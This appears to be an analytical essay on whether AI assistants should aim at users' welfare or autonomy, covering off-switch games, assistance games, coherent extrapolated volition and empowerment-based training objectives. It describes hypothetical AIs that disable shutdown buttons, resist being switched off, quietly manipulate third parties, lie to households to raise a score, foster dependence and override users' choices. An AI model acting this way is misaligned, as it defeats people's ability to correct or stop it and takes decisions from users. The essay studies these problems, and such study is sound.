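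The pension fund is also a good thing to delegate, because Joan knows what she wants from it and would learn little by choosing it herself. But she won't notice a bad fund as readily as a bad dinner. The adviser should therefore ask when she hopes to retire and how large a loss she could tolerate, recommend a fund, and wait for her approval. Once a year, someone with no stake in the result should send her a comparison of the fund's fees and returns with those of a cheap index fund. If she has a husband who will also depend on the pension, he should have a say.

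Joan can take the decision back as long as she can see where her money is and move it, even if she isn't good at picking funds. If after a few years she tells the adviser to switch funds without asking, it can agree, provided it notifies her and gives her time to cancel. Insisting on her approval forever would be the kind of forced choice Sunstein objects to.

### "Decide whom I marry and what I should want"

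The first half of this request involves another person, who must make their own decision. An adviser can't consent to a marriage for Joan either, since a valid wedding requires her agreement. Before that point, it can look for people she might like, arrange introductions, and tell her bluntly that the man she is seeing treats her badly. It shouldn't write her messages to a man who thinks he is getting to know her. If she asks which of two people she should marry, it can answer and explain its reasons and doubts.

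Joan might decide in advance to follow that answer, much as some people accept a spouse their parents have chosen. The adviser needn't stop her, but it should make clear that she can refuse at any point, including the morning of the wedding. It should also suggest that she spend plenty of time with the man first. She can reconsider after marrying him, but leaving would be hard, and if they have children she can't return to where she started.

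The adviser should decline the second half of Joan's request. She can judge a pension fund by what she wants, but if the adviser picks what she wants, she runs into McCord's problem of judging the adviser by a standard it gave her. She could also take the decision back only if she still wanted to, and whether she wants to is one of the things she has asked the adviser to decide. A time limit wouldn't fix this, because by the end of the year the adviser would have shaped the person deciding whether to renew. This is closer to Mill's slave than anything else she could ask for, even though no one would force her to stay.

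But people who ask what they should want are often just stuck, and a flat refusal would be unkind. The adviser can tell Joan which of her past aims she seemed to care about most, describe lives she hasn't considered, and say which it thinks would suit her. It might suggest that she write down what she hopes to get out of volunteering at a local excavation, then try it for a month. Afterwards, she can compare her notes with how it went and decide whether she wants more.

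## Choosing between welfare and autonomy as the long-term target

When Joan asks the adviser to run her life, its response depends on what its developer trained it to aim at. With today's systems, a badly chosen aim mostly leads to bad advice. A superintelligent assistant, one far better than people at nearly every mental task, would also find ways to reach its aim that the developer never considered, so a small flaw in the aim could matter a great deal.

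To compare the possible aims, suppose Joan understands the assistant's whole case for the office but still insists on the dig. Suppose also that the assistant is right, and that she will be worse off at the dig unless having chosen for herself makes up for it.

### Five aims and one stubborn user

Under *welfare maximization*, the assistant would let Joan go only if stopping her did more harm than the worse job would. An open veto might make her so angry that letting her go would be better. But the assistant would have good reason to quietly talk the director of the dig into withdrawing the offer, because Joan would be disappointed for a month and then settle into the better job.

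A developer could instead have the assistant satisfy Joan's preferences. If it does what she says, it books her flight, but it would do so even if she had misread the contract. A common proposal is therefore to have the assistant infer what she wants from everything she says and does. It might then conclude that Joan mainly wants to be happy, and treat her insistence on the dig as a mistake about what would make her happy.

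A third aim is what people would want if they were better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B. He asks for box A, but in another sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humankind's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The superintelligence would act on this volition only to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree.

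Fred would accept box B as soon as he learned that it held the diamond. Joan has the facts and still wants the dig, so a version of her who preferred the office would have to differ in more than what she knew. Yudkowsky thinks that if a friend hears your argument and still disagrees, you should accept their decision. He doesn't apply that rule to a superintelligence, because a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it wouldn't be helping him. But he wants a superintelligence to be more willing to prevent what people would predictably regret than to steer them toward something specific, and to leave options open when it can't predict what they will decide.

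That makes it hard to say what would happen to Joan. The answer depends on what humankind would want, and better-informed people might well agree that machines shouldn't overrule anyone about a job, but nobody can check that. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that people's values might not converge at all, and that Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the idea only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, which makes it a poor choice for anyone's first superintelligence.

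The fourth aim is welfare with autonomy as one component. An assistant with this aim lets Joan go if making the choice herself adds more to her welfare than the office would, and otherwise overrules her. A pay rise at the office could be enough to make it overrule her. It might also overrule Joan if that allowed two other people to make their own decisions, because it adds up everyone's autonomy along with everything else.

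Finally, the assistant could pursue Joan's welfare within the limits of her decision rights. It would tell her the dig is a mistake, then help her negotiate a better contract for it. If it became surer that she was wrong, it would argue harder, within reason, but she would still decide.

### When an assistant stops asking

The second aim, satisfying inferred preferences, might protect Joan's decisions without a special rule, because an assistant that isn't sure what she wants has a reason to ask her. Researchers study this idea with *assistance games*, models in which an AI doesn't know a person's preferences but tries to satisfy them, learning about them from what the person does.

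In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used such a model to work out when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth zero.

If the person never makes a mistake, asking her before acting is at least as good as anything else the AI could do, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is strictly better whenever the AI thinks there is some chance the action is good and some chance it is bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

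But people do make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the person misjudges it 20% of the time. Let *p* be the AI's probability that the action is good. Then the two options are worth:

- Acting alone: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10
- Asking first: 10 × 0.8*p* − 10 × 0.2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2

If the AI is 70% sure, asking is worth 5 and acting alone is worth 4, so it asks. If it is 95% sure, asking is worth 7.5 and acting alone is worth 9, so it acts alone. The two options are worth the same at 80%, which is also how often the person judges correctly. In this version of the game, the AI asks only when its confidence is lower than the person's accuracy.

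In Joan's case, the action is accepting the office on her behalf, and its value is measured relative to the dig. She is right 60% of the time, so the assistant stops asking once it is more than 60% sure that the office is better. When it is 90% sure, acting alone is worth 8 and asking is worth 5. Even if it asked and she said no, it should still be about 86% sure that the office is better, the same figure as in the opening example.

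So the assistant in this game defers only because it doesn't know what the person wants, and it defers less as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise argue that an AI has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain what the person wants and assumes she is good at choosing it. They add that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

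Acting alone works well if the AI's confidence is justified, but can lead to large losses if it isn't. Suppose the AI is 95% sure, but actions like this one turn out well only 60% of the time. Acting alone is then actually worth 2 and asking is worth 4, but the AI doesn't ask. A developer could try to prevent this by making the AI less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this encourages the AI to wait, but past a certain point it also makes the AI less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

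### What an assistant gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer game, in which a person gives a robot a series of orders and the robot infers her preferences from them. If the robot models her correctly, acting on its best estimate of what she wants works at least as well on average as always obeying, and better unless she is perfectly rational. As the robot learns her preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that best satisfy them. Disobeying eventually helps most with the people who choose worst, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

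The result depends on the robot's model being correct. When the model left out some of the features that the simulated person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

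This matters for autonomy because a developer might leave out whether a person made the choice herself. If the assistant's model of Joan includes pay, comfort and enjoyment but not who chose the job, her insistence on the dig looks like an error. Each time she insists on deciding for herself, she seems less rational and the case for overruling her looks stronger.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only information about the person. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

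According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether the behavior of such systems is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that it is a bug, using a game in which the AI has a 10% chance of an error in its reward function. A faulty AI ignores the instruction to shut down, and the person loses 50 points in half of those cases. The average loss is 2.5 points, while the most anyone can win is 2, so the person would do better not to switch the AI on. Forcing the AI to obey the shutdown instruction makes the game worth 0.9 points to her. But if the AI can avoid situations in which the instruction would work, she can again expect to lose points.

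Very small doubts about a person's reliability can also lead an AI assistant to stop deferring to them. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that is 90% sure Alice will like an expensive hotel, with a value to her anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is perfectly reliable. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking. Neth points out that this assistant would still choose to hear Alice's answer if it could ignore it, so an assistant can value information from people without deferring to them.

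*Human Control* (2023) proves that four conditions are together enough for an AI in an assistance game to respect a request to shut down. One is that the person never asks for a shutdown she doesn't need. Joan fails that condition because we assume that the offer she is refusing would be good for her.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could foresee a time when it had learned everything it could about people's preferences, and would therefore resist being switched off now so that it could act on its conclusions later, even if they were terrible. Russell replied that the AI could become certain of something terrible only if its starting beliefs had ruled out the truth. He added that if its final picture of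 human preferences were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than on their own.

Russell's reply may well be right about welfare, but it makes the problem for autonomy clearer. An assistant that could give Joan 99.9% of the best possible life would rarely need to ask her anything. She would still make her own decisions only if the assistant had learned that she preferred to strongly enough.

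A developer who wants the assistant to defer to Joan even when it is sure she is wrong must therefore build in that deference separately. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes how his dog would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. He explains this by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. The assistant could similarly prefer that Joan take the office unless she has said no. Thorstad warns that many technical solutions to the shutdown problem make AI systems perform much worse. In Joan's case the loss seems small, since by the earlier figures she made 85 good choices in a hundred with an adviser that could only persuade her and 90 with one that could overrule her.

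Carey's last game, where the AI avoids the button, poses the harder problem. An assistant that maximizes Joan's welfare within limits will look for any way to increase it that the limits don't forbid. If the only limit is that it can't accept a job for her, it can still talk to the director of the dig, or spend three years making office life sound appealing. The limits have to cover how the assistant influences her choices as well as whether it overrides them.

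### An assistant that changes what people want

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that a powerful AI would influence people's intentions, and that this undermines the usual standard for safe AI, which is that a system does what people intend. If developers train an AI to satisfy intentions, one of the easiest ways for it to succeed is to make those intentions simpler. People would then lose agency, by which the paper means control over their present and future goals, even if the AI never sought power or disobeyed an order. They might not notice, because a person can feel in control of a choice that something else caused.

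Mitelut and colleagues simulated people choosing actions with the help of an AI that was truthful, never forced anyone and followed the people's intentions. Chance differences could still grow into lasting biases that reduced the simulated people's agency. When the AI could also affect their values, it changed those values drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them.

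A rough calculation shows how such a weak influence can eventually outweigh stronger ones. Suppose that every day other influences push Joan's taste for adventure one unit up or down at random, while the assistant pushes it a fiftieth of a unit down. The random pushes mostly cancel out, so after 2,500 days, or about seven years, they have typically moved it about 50 units in one direction or the other. The assistant's pushes all go the same way, so they have also moved it 50 units, and from then on their total effect is typically larger than that of everything else combined.

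Apart from the AI, the influences in the simulation were random, whereas Joan's mother, her archaeologist friends and advertisers all push her consistently. The simulated people were also simple learning programs in simple environments. The results therefore show that people *can* lose agency under a truthful AI, but they give very little indication of how fast it would happen to anyone. They also don't show that every such change is bad. If Joan comes to like offices because the assistant told her true things about them, she may have lost nothing.

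Mitelut and colleagues want developers to make agency a goal of its own, separate from satisfying people's intentions, and suggest a hard limit on how far an AI may influence values. The limit seems the better idea. Making agency a separate goal requires someone to assess how each action will affect people's future agency, and the paper argues that AI systems will increasingly have to do this because people can't. An assistant doing this might block the dig to protect Joan's later options. Dworkin's explanation of the slavery contract had the same problem. The paper discusses objections to its proposals, including that nobody could compute such assessments for everyone and that protecting agency would slow AI progress.

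### Living beside superior minds

If a superintelligence managed everything perfectly, it isn't obvious what would be left for people to do. Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* starts from this problem. According to the summary in *David Udell's Shortform*, the book's premise is that machines would be better than people at leisure as well as at work. Nobody would need to study, because a machine could painlessly put the knowledge in their heads.

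In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complains about a well-known fictional version of this future, in which kindly superintelligences run a rich society and humans are no longer the main characters. He would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without superior minds around, and he asks whether readers would too. He wants people to make their own destiny, growing more intelligent over time and deciding later what other minds to create. He wouldn't be satisfied with inventing small jobs for people that a machine could instantly do better.

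This appeals to what readers would like, and some will like being looked after. One commenter replied that people need such machines to protect them from other people who want power. But Yudkowsky's question does separate good conditions from good decisions, both of which superior minds might provide. Someone could welcome the medicine and the wealth and still not want a machine to decide what her life is for.

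Good conditions also make bad decisions less harmful. Joan loses a lot by choosing the dig if it means poverty in old age. If everyone has a secure income and excellent healthcare, the difference between her two jobs might fall from 10 points to 2. With the earlier figures, letting the adviser decide would then gain her an average of 0.6 points instead of 3, while making the choice herself might be worth as much to her as before. So even a welfare maximizer that counted autonomy as part of wellbeing might leave people more personal choices as it got better at everything else. The argument doesn't extend to decisions about war or the use of other planets, where better technology would raise the stakes.

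### Letting reflective AIs make the largest decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. On this view, developers can train AIs to be more virtuous than people, whom evolution shaped with no regard for morality. AIs could also become much more intelligent than people, and could decide faster when technology is changing too quickly for human institutions.

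Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that reflect on ethics and change their minds for good reasons. Today's values probably contain serious moral errors, and AIs that simply copied those values might make the errors permanent. He thinks that before people hand decisions over to AIs, they should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, and have preferences that are coherent but not fixed. The AIs should also have done well on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and people should have spent time making the largest decisions mostly in consultation with them.

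This argument depends heavily on how much better the best future would be than the alternatives. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. He expects an unguided future if people stay in charge, and guesses that it would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The best future would then be worth more than a hundred times as much as the unguided one, so a handover with a 1% chance of producing the best future would be at least as good as keeping control, even if it were worthless the other 99% of the time. The conclusion could reverse if some failed handovers led to futures much worse than worthless, such as ones full of suffering.

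He compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters also let others decide. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, and it is unclear how people could dismiss AIs that controlled the legal system. In reply to worries about disenfranchisement, he also says that, on several plausible views, a system of government is good if it makes good decisions. Estlund would answer that being right doesn't give the AIs the authority to rule. A stronger reply is that AIs might have interests that entitle them to a vote. If they do, excluding them would also need a defense, although a right to vote wouldn't entitle them to make nearly every decision.

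The conditions are also hard to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are good at philosophy, but he also expects good AIs to hold some moral views that no human holds. Philosophers would have the most trouble telling whether those views were insights or persuasive mistakes. A record of running companies well wouldn't show that AIs are good at philosophy, because a company's results show up within years and its owners broadly agree on what counts as success.

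None of this has much to do with Joan's job. Bentham's Bulldog himself proposes a compromise in which people keep nearby resources and stay involved in the decisions they care about most. Someone could let AIs manage asteroid defense and still think Joan should choose for herself between the office and the dig.

### Keeping later choices open

People who can't decide between welfare and autonomy have a reason to protect autonomy for now, since they could probably switch to welfare later. A society that governs itself can vote to hand over more decisions, but a welfare maximizer in full control would have reason to stop people from taking decisions back if it expected them to choose badly.

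Suppose handing over control is worth 100 if welfare maximization turns out to be the right aim and 0 if it doesn't, while keeping control is worth 60 either way. For someone who is 80% sure of welfare maximization, handing over control now is worth 80 on average, which is better than keeping it forever. But suppose people could find out which aim is right by keeping control for another generation, and that this delay would reduce the value of either outcome by 10. For the same person, waiting would have an 80% chance of being worth 90 and a 20% chance of being worth 50. That averages 82, slightly better than handing over control now.

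If the loss from waiting were 15, because people were handling a dangerous period badly, waiting would be worth only 77. Even with the original loss, anyone more than about 83% sure should hand over at once. The case for waiting therefore weakens as people become surer, much as the AI's reason to ask does in the off-switch game. Anyone who wants autonomy to last however much people learn has to rely on the claim that people have a right to decide.

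Delaying a handover of decisions to AI is pointless unless people learn something from the delay and can act on it. A generation that lets its assistants choose its jobs, homes and politics may be unable to judge whether a handover would be wise. This is a reason for people to stay practised at making decisions and to keep the right to make them, though they could still let an assistant choose their pension fund.

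A developer also should not fix autonomy too firmly as the aim. An assistant that never let people give up the right to make a decision, however carefully they had thought about it, would take a choice away from them too. The developer should make the assistant's limits hard for the assistant to change, but give people a slow, public way to change them.

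## Writing human autonomy into a training objective

To train an assistant to keep people in charge of their own lives, a developer needs a way to score how well it does so. User approval is a poor score because, according to *Who's in Charge?*, optimizing for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment. Researchers have mostly tried to score *empowerment* directly, meaning how much a person's actions can determine what happens. An assistant that maximized it would try to make sure that Joan could have either the dig or the office, without needing to know which is better for her.

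### Measuring control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). They borrowed it from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the most information that a sender can get through it. Here the sender is a person, her actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. In symbols, her empowerment in state *s* is

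E(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S′* | *s*),

where *A* is her sequence of actions and *S′* is the state some steps later. The mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about that later state. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions, so E describes what she could bring about, whatever she actually does.

Suppose Joan can click "office" or "dig", and her assistant sends the acceptance she clicked. Her click decides between two outcomes, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the assistant accepts the office whatever she clicks, she has 0 bits. If it sends the wrong acceptance 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes her actions can produce. *Empowerment*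 (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes an early example in a ten-by-ten maze. An agent that can take five steps can reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where it starts, so it has between 3.46 and 5.52 bits.

An assistant that always sent the opposite acceptance would also give Joan 1 bit, because anyone who knew about the reversal could still get either job. The measure tracks Joan's influence, which helps her only if she knows how to use it.

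### Clearing the way

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used empowerment to train assistants in *AvE*. They imagine someone whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end, or move the objects and let her walk. Both get her there, but only the second leaves her free to turn round or stop halfway. Opening a door doesn't increase her empowerment if the door is too small for her or leads somewhere she can already go.

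In one simulation, blocks surrounded a person on all four sides, and a robot that could move the blocks didn't know where she wanted to go. A robot that inferred her goal from her movements did best when it had only two candidate goals and one was right. She then always reached her goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't among the candidates, she reached it only 55% of the time, because the robot sometimes pushed a block onto it. When that happened, she waited beside the block, and the robot learned nothing more. With a robot that increased her empowerment, she always reached her goal but took 4.8 steps on average. Du and colleagues also had real people land a simulated spacecraft, and assistance based on a simplified version of the empowerment measure raised their success rate.

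*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to larger problems, including a cooperative cooking game. It replaced the maximum in Klyubin's definition with what the person actually does, and called the result *effective empowerment*. This quantity is much easier to estimate, and the paper proved that increasing it guarantees people a minimum average reward over a long enough period. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which doesn't fit someone like Joan, who has wanted one particular thing since she was sixteen.

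Effective empowerment also depends on how undecided a person is. If Joan is certain to click "dig", her click carries no information, so her effective empowerment at that moment is zero even though both jobs are open to her. In principle, an assistant could raise its score by making her less certain.

### Stopping at the decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied effective empowerment to a language model that helps people write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has something to decide.

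Their method needs only finished programs, with no ratings from users:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely each possible length of the real continuation was, given only the code before the cut.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that much and then stop.

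Suppose the model gives the next three words of a program probabilities of 98%, 97% and 95%, or about 90% combined. The fourth word is the name of a function, and the model gives it only 30%, which brings the total down to 27%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. This relates to empowerment because a person's next word can't carry much information about the future if anybody could have predicted it. By writing the predictable words, the assistant gets the programmer sooner to a point where her choice makes a difference.

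In the main test with people, 18 programmers tried a problem alone and then with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The empowerment assistant was trained with the new method, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would most enjoy using the empowerment assistant. It made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. When asked which assistant's suggestions were more relevant, 61% chose the empowerment assistant, a result that could easily be chance.

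These figures imply that people accepted fewer suggestions in total from the assistant they preferred, roughly 17 per person compared with 21. They seem to have liked being interrupted less, but an assistant that just made suggestions less often might have provided much of that benefit. The threshold in this study was also much looser, at about 6%, so the assistant could write well past the first uncertain word.

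The simulations compare the method with more alternatives, including assistants trained to write suggestions of fixed or random length. A larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With Google's Gemma 3 in that role and a small Llama model assisting, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems using the method, compared with 7.0% using the best alternative. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. When a small Qwen model assisted that same programmer, the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a gap that could be noise. The simulated programmer couldn't change code after accepting it, so bad suggestions did more harm than they would to a person, who could delete them.

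### Why life isn't boilerplate

All of these experiments used competition-style programming problems, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. Such problems come with a stated goal and tests that show within seconds whether the program works. Joan has no such tests for her choice of career. A fifteen-minute session also can't show whether people become worse programmers after years of having the easy parts written for them.

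A more basic difficulty is that the method leaves people the unpredictable decisions, which aren't always the important ones. Joan's choice of sandwich may be hard to predict, while an assistant with ten years of her messages might be 95% certain that she will take the dig. Under the rule for code, the assistant should leave the sandwich to her and accept the dig on her behalf. Ellis and colleagues suggest a similar future use, in which an assistant takes an action for a person when it infers that she would predictably take it herself. This would save Joan trouble with her electricity bill. But as assistants get better at predicting people, they would leave them fewer decisions, and an assistant that could predict Joan perfectly would leave her none. Even if it did exactly what she would have done, she would lose the practice that comes from deciding and the chance to surprise everyone, including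 herself.

The cut-off for life advice would therefore have to depend on how predictable Joan is and also, as with requests to delegate, on the stakes and whether she could undo the decision.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a complaint about Klyubin's measure, which is that it counts a person's influence on the world without asking whether she could attain her goals. For each goal *g* that a person might have, their measure takes *C*(*g*), the probability that she would attain it, discounted for delay. The AI estimates this probability from a model of how she would act if she had that goal, including her mistakes. Her power, in bits, is

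*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum covers all her possible goals. The parameter ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and says how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Ignoring delay, Joan's power would then be:

- Four goals, each certain if she tries for it: log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits
- Four goals, each with an 80% chance: log₂(4 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.36 bits
- One goal, which the AI has chosen for her: log₂(1) = 0 bits

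The last line holds however good the AI's choice is. An assistant that accepted the office for Joan would leave her with 0 bits even if it was right that she would be happier there. The AI never tries to work out what she wants, so it can't become sure enough of her wishes to stop asking, as an AI in an assistance game can. For anyone who wants deference to last, this is the proposal's most attractive feature. But unreliability reduces the score sharply. If Joan had a 50% chance of getting whichever of four things she tried for, she would score 0, the same as someone with no choice.

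The AI calculates a shortfall of 2^(−ξ*I*) for each person and tries to keep the total across people low. With ξ (xi) set to 1, someone with 0 bits of power has a shortfall of 1, someone with 1 bit has ½, and someone with 2 bits has ¼. Giving more power to a person who already has plenty therefore hardly changes the total. Suppose Joan and her neighbor have 1 bit each, so their total shortfall is 1. If the AI takes away Joan's last choice, her shortfall alone rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however much power the neighbor gains.

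That protection depends on how many other people there are. With two neighbors, also at 1 bit each, the total starts at 1.5. If taking away Joan's choice raised both neighbors to 3 bits, the total would fall to 1.25, so the AI would take her choice away. Heitzig and Potham prove that the AI won't take a person's last bit to benefit up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. To protect Joan when there are a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. But at that setting, raising one person from 0 to 0.05 bits counts for more than giving half a million people with 1 bit each unlimited power. Joan's decision right isn't supposed to depend on how many neighbors she has, so a developer would have to add it as a separate rule.

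The AI then adds up this combined power over time, giving less weight to distant or uncertain futures and more to periods when people have little power. It chooses among actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, and a developer can set how strongly it favors them. Heitzig and Potham don't want the AI to push their measure as high as possible, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power and the AI might sacrifice those.

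### How long a menu, and how many confirmations

Maximizing Klyubin's empowerment for Joan would mean giving her as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's AI would stop adding options at some point, because people pick the wrong thing more often from long menus. Heitzig and Potham model someone who picks the option she wants from a menu of *k* with probability e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The best menu length is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

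Suppose β is 3 and ζ is 2. With a menu of five options, Joan gets what she wants about 83% of the time, and her power is 1.8 bits. The menu that gives her the most power, 2.4 bits, has 19 options, but she gets what she wants from it only 53% of the time. When ζ is 2, the AI will always lengthen the menu until she succeeds only a little more than half the time, and few people would want a job adviser to do that. Raising ζ to 5 brings the best menu down to about five options, so a developer shouldn't adopt the suggested value of 2 just because it simplifies the mathematics.

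The result on confirmations is more reassuring. Suppose Joan gives the wrong order 10% of the time by mistake, each exchange takes one step, and the AI discounts her success by 1% for every step of delay. The AI can obey at once or ask her to confirm, starting again if her answers don't match. Her discounted chance of getting what she meant is:

- Obeying at once: 0.891
- Asking for one confirmation: 0.964
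- Asking for two: 0.958

So the AI asks once and then obeys. Asking again would catch a few more mistakes but take more time than it saved. An AI that maximized Klyubin's measure wouldn't ask at all, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

These mistakes are slips, like clicking the wrong button. The mistakes behind Joan's 40% error rate in choosing jobs are different, because she would confirm a bad choice as readily as a good one. The AI would book her flight to the dig after one confirmation, without considering whether she would be happy there. A developer who wants the AI to warn her first would have to get that warning from another part of the system.

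### An AI that resists its own removal

Heitzig and Potham analyze an AI with two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. They find that the AI will usually disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working, because a pause only interrupts its help while destruction ends it permanently. The AI may also disable the pause button if it thinks that people depend on it heavily or would pause it often, so it becomes harder to stop the more useful it is, or believes it is.

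In the paper's numerical example, an AI that raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits tolerates the pause button only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. The example appears to use a different formula from the exponential one the paper derives for the AI's objective. With the exponential formula and the inequality settings at 1, the limit would be closer to 1 in 1,000.

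Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this behavior is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power overall. But that is true only if the AI's model of the world is right and the measure of human power captures what matters. People most need an off switch when the model or the measure is wrong. The switch should therefore work whatever the AI calculates, so the developer can't rely on this objective to keep it working.

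### False beliefs and dependence

The AI might also mislead people about one another. Suppose Joan and her neighbors would all benefit from a shared nursery, but each will pay for it only if the others do. The AI could falsely tell each household that the others have already agreed. They would get the nursery, which would let everyone do more and so raise the score. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other's behavior and what the AI expects. That would discourage this lie, but not false statements about other things, such as the dig's finances.

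The basic objective doesn't discourage dependence either. Suppose the AI can do Joan's paperwork for her, which gives her 4 bits while the AI works and 0 if it fails. Or it can teach her to do the paperwork, which gives her 3 bits while the AI works and 2 if it fails. An AI that assumes it will never fail does the paperwork. Heitzig and Potham's remedy is to make the AI assume some risk that it will break down, or even turn against people. In a one-step version of their formula with the inequality settings at 1, it would teach Joan only if that risk were above about 8%. A developer who entered a realistic 1% would still get an AI that makes people dependent, so the assumed risk has to be higher than the real one, and somebody has to decide how much higher.

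Heitzig and Potham also mention the risk that an AI doing research for people may gain more power than they do, because only the AI can understand some of the findings.

### Options without autonomy

Even an AI with none of these faults could score well while Joan stopped running her own life. If an assistant carries out any order perfectly, Joan can attain every goal on the list by asking, so her power is enormous. If she then takes its first suggestion about everything for ten years, her ability to direct her own life probably declines, but her score doesn't. With the assumed risk of a breakdown, her score would reflect some of that loss, because it would depend partly on what she can do alone.

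Manipulation is harder to detect. Each *C*(*g*) is the chance that Joan would attain a goal *if* she had it, and the formula does not depend on whether she has the goal or how she came to have it. An assistant could use one-sided stories to talk her out of archaeology, yet leave her fully able to join the dig, without lowering its score. Mitelut and colleagues worried about this kind of influence. Effective empowerment might reflect the change, since Joan would behave more predictably if she wanted only one thing, but it would reflect a sincere commitment in the same way.

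Commitments cause a related problem. Having a child or taking a vow closes off many other goals, and for many people that is part of the point. Joan's power might be highest if she never settled on anything. Because the objective counts her later power as well as her present power, the AI might withhold the means for a choice that would limit her later options. Heitzig and Potham expect it to hand over the means of self-harm only if it estimates that she very probably won't harm herself. This caution is easy to accept for self-harm, but the same calculation could apply to a badly paid career abroad.

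### Which goals to count

If the assistant can paint Joan's kitchen in any of 64 colors, she gets 6 bits. If it lets her choose between the dig and the office, she gets 1 bit. An AI that could offer her only one of these choices would therefore offer the paint colors. The formula doesn't weight a career above a kitchen, and adding such a weight would require a view about what is worth wanting, which the approach is meant to avoid.

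Researchers already face a version of this choice in much simpler settings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment through a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game. They counted only the agents' inventory. Early in training, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night when enemies appeared. If Ji and colleagues had also counted health and hunger, an agent could have earned credit for being able to make itself ill.

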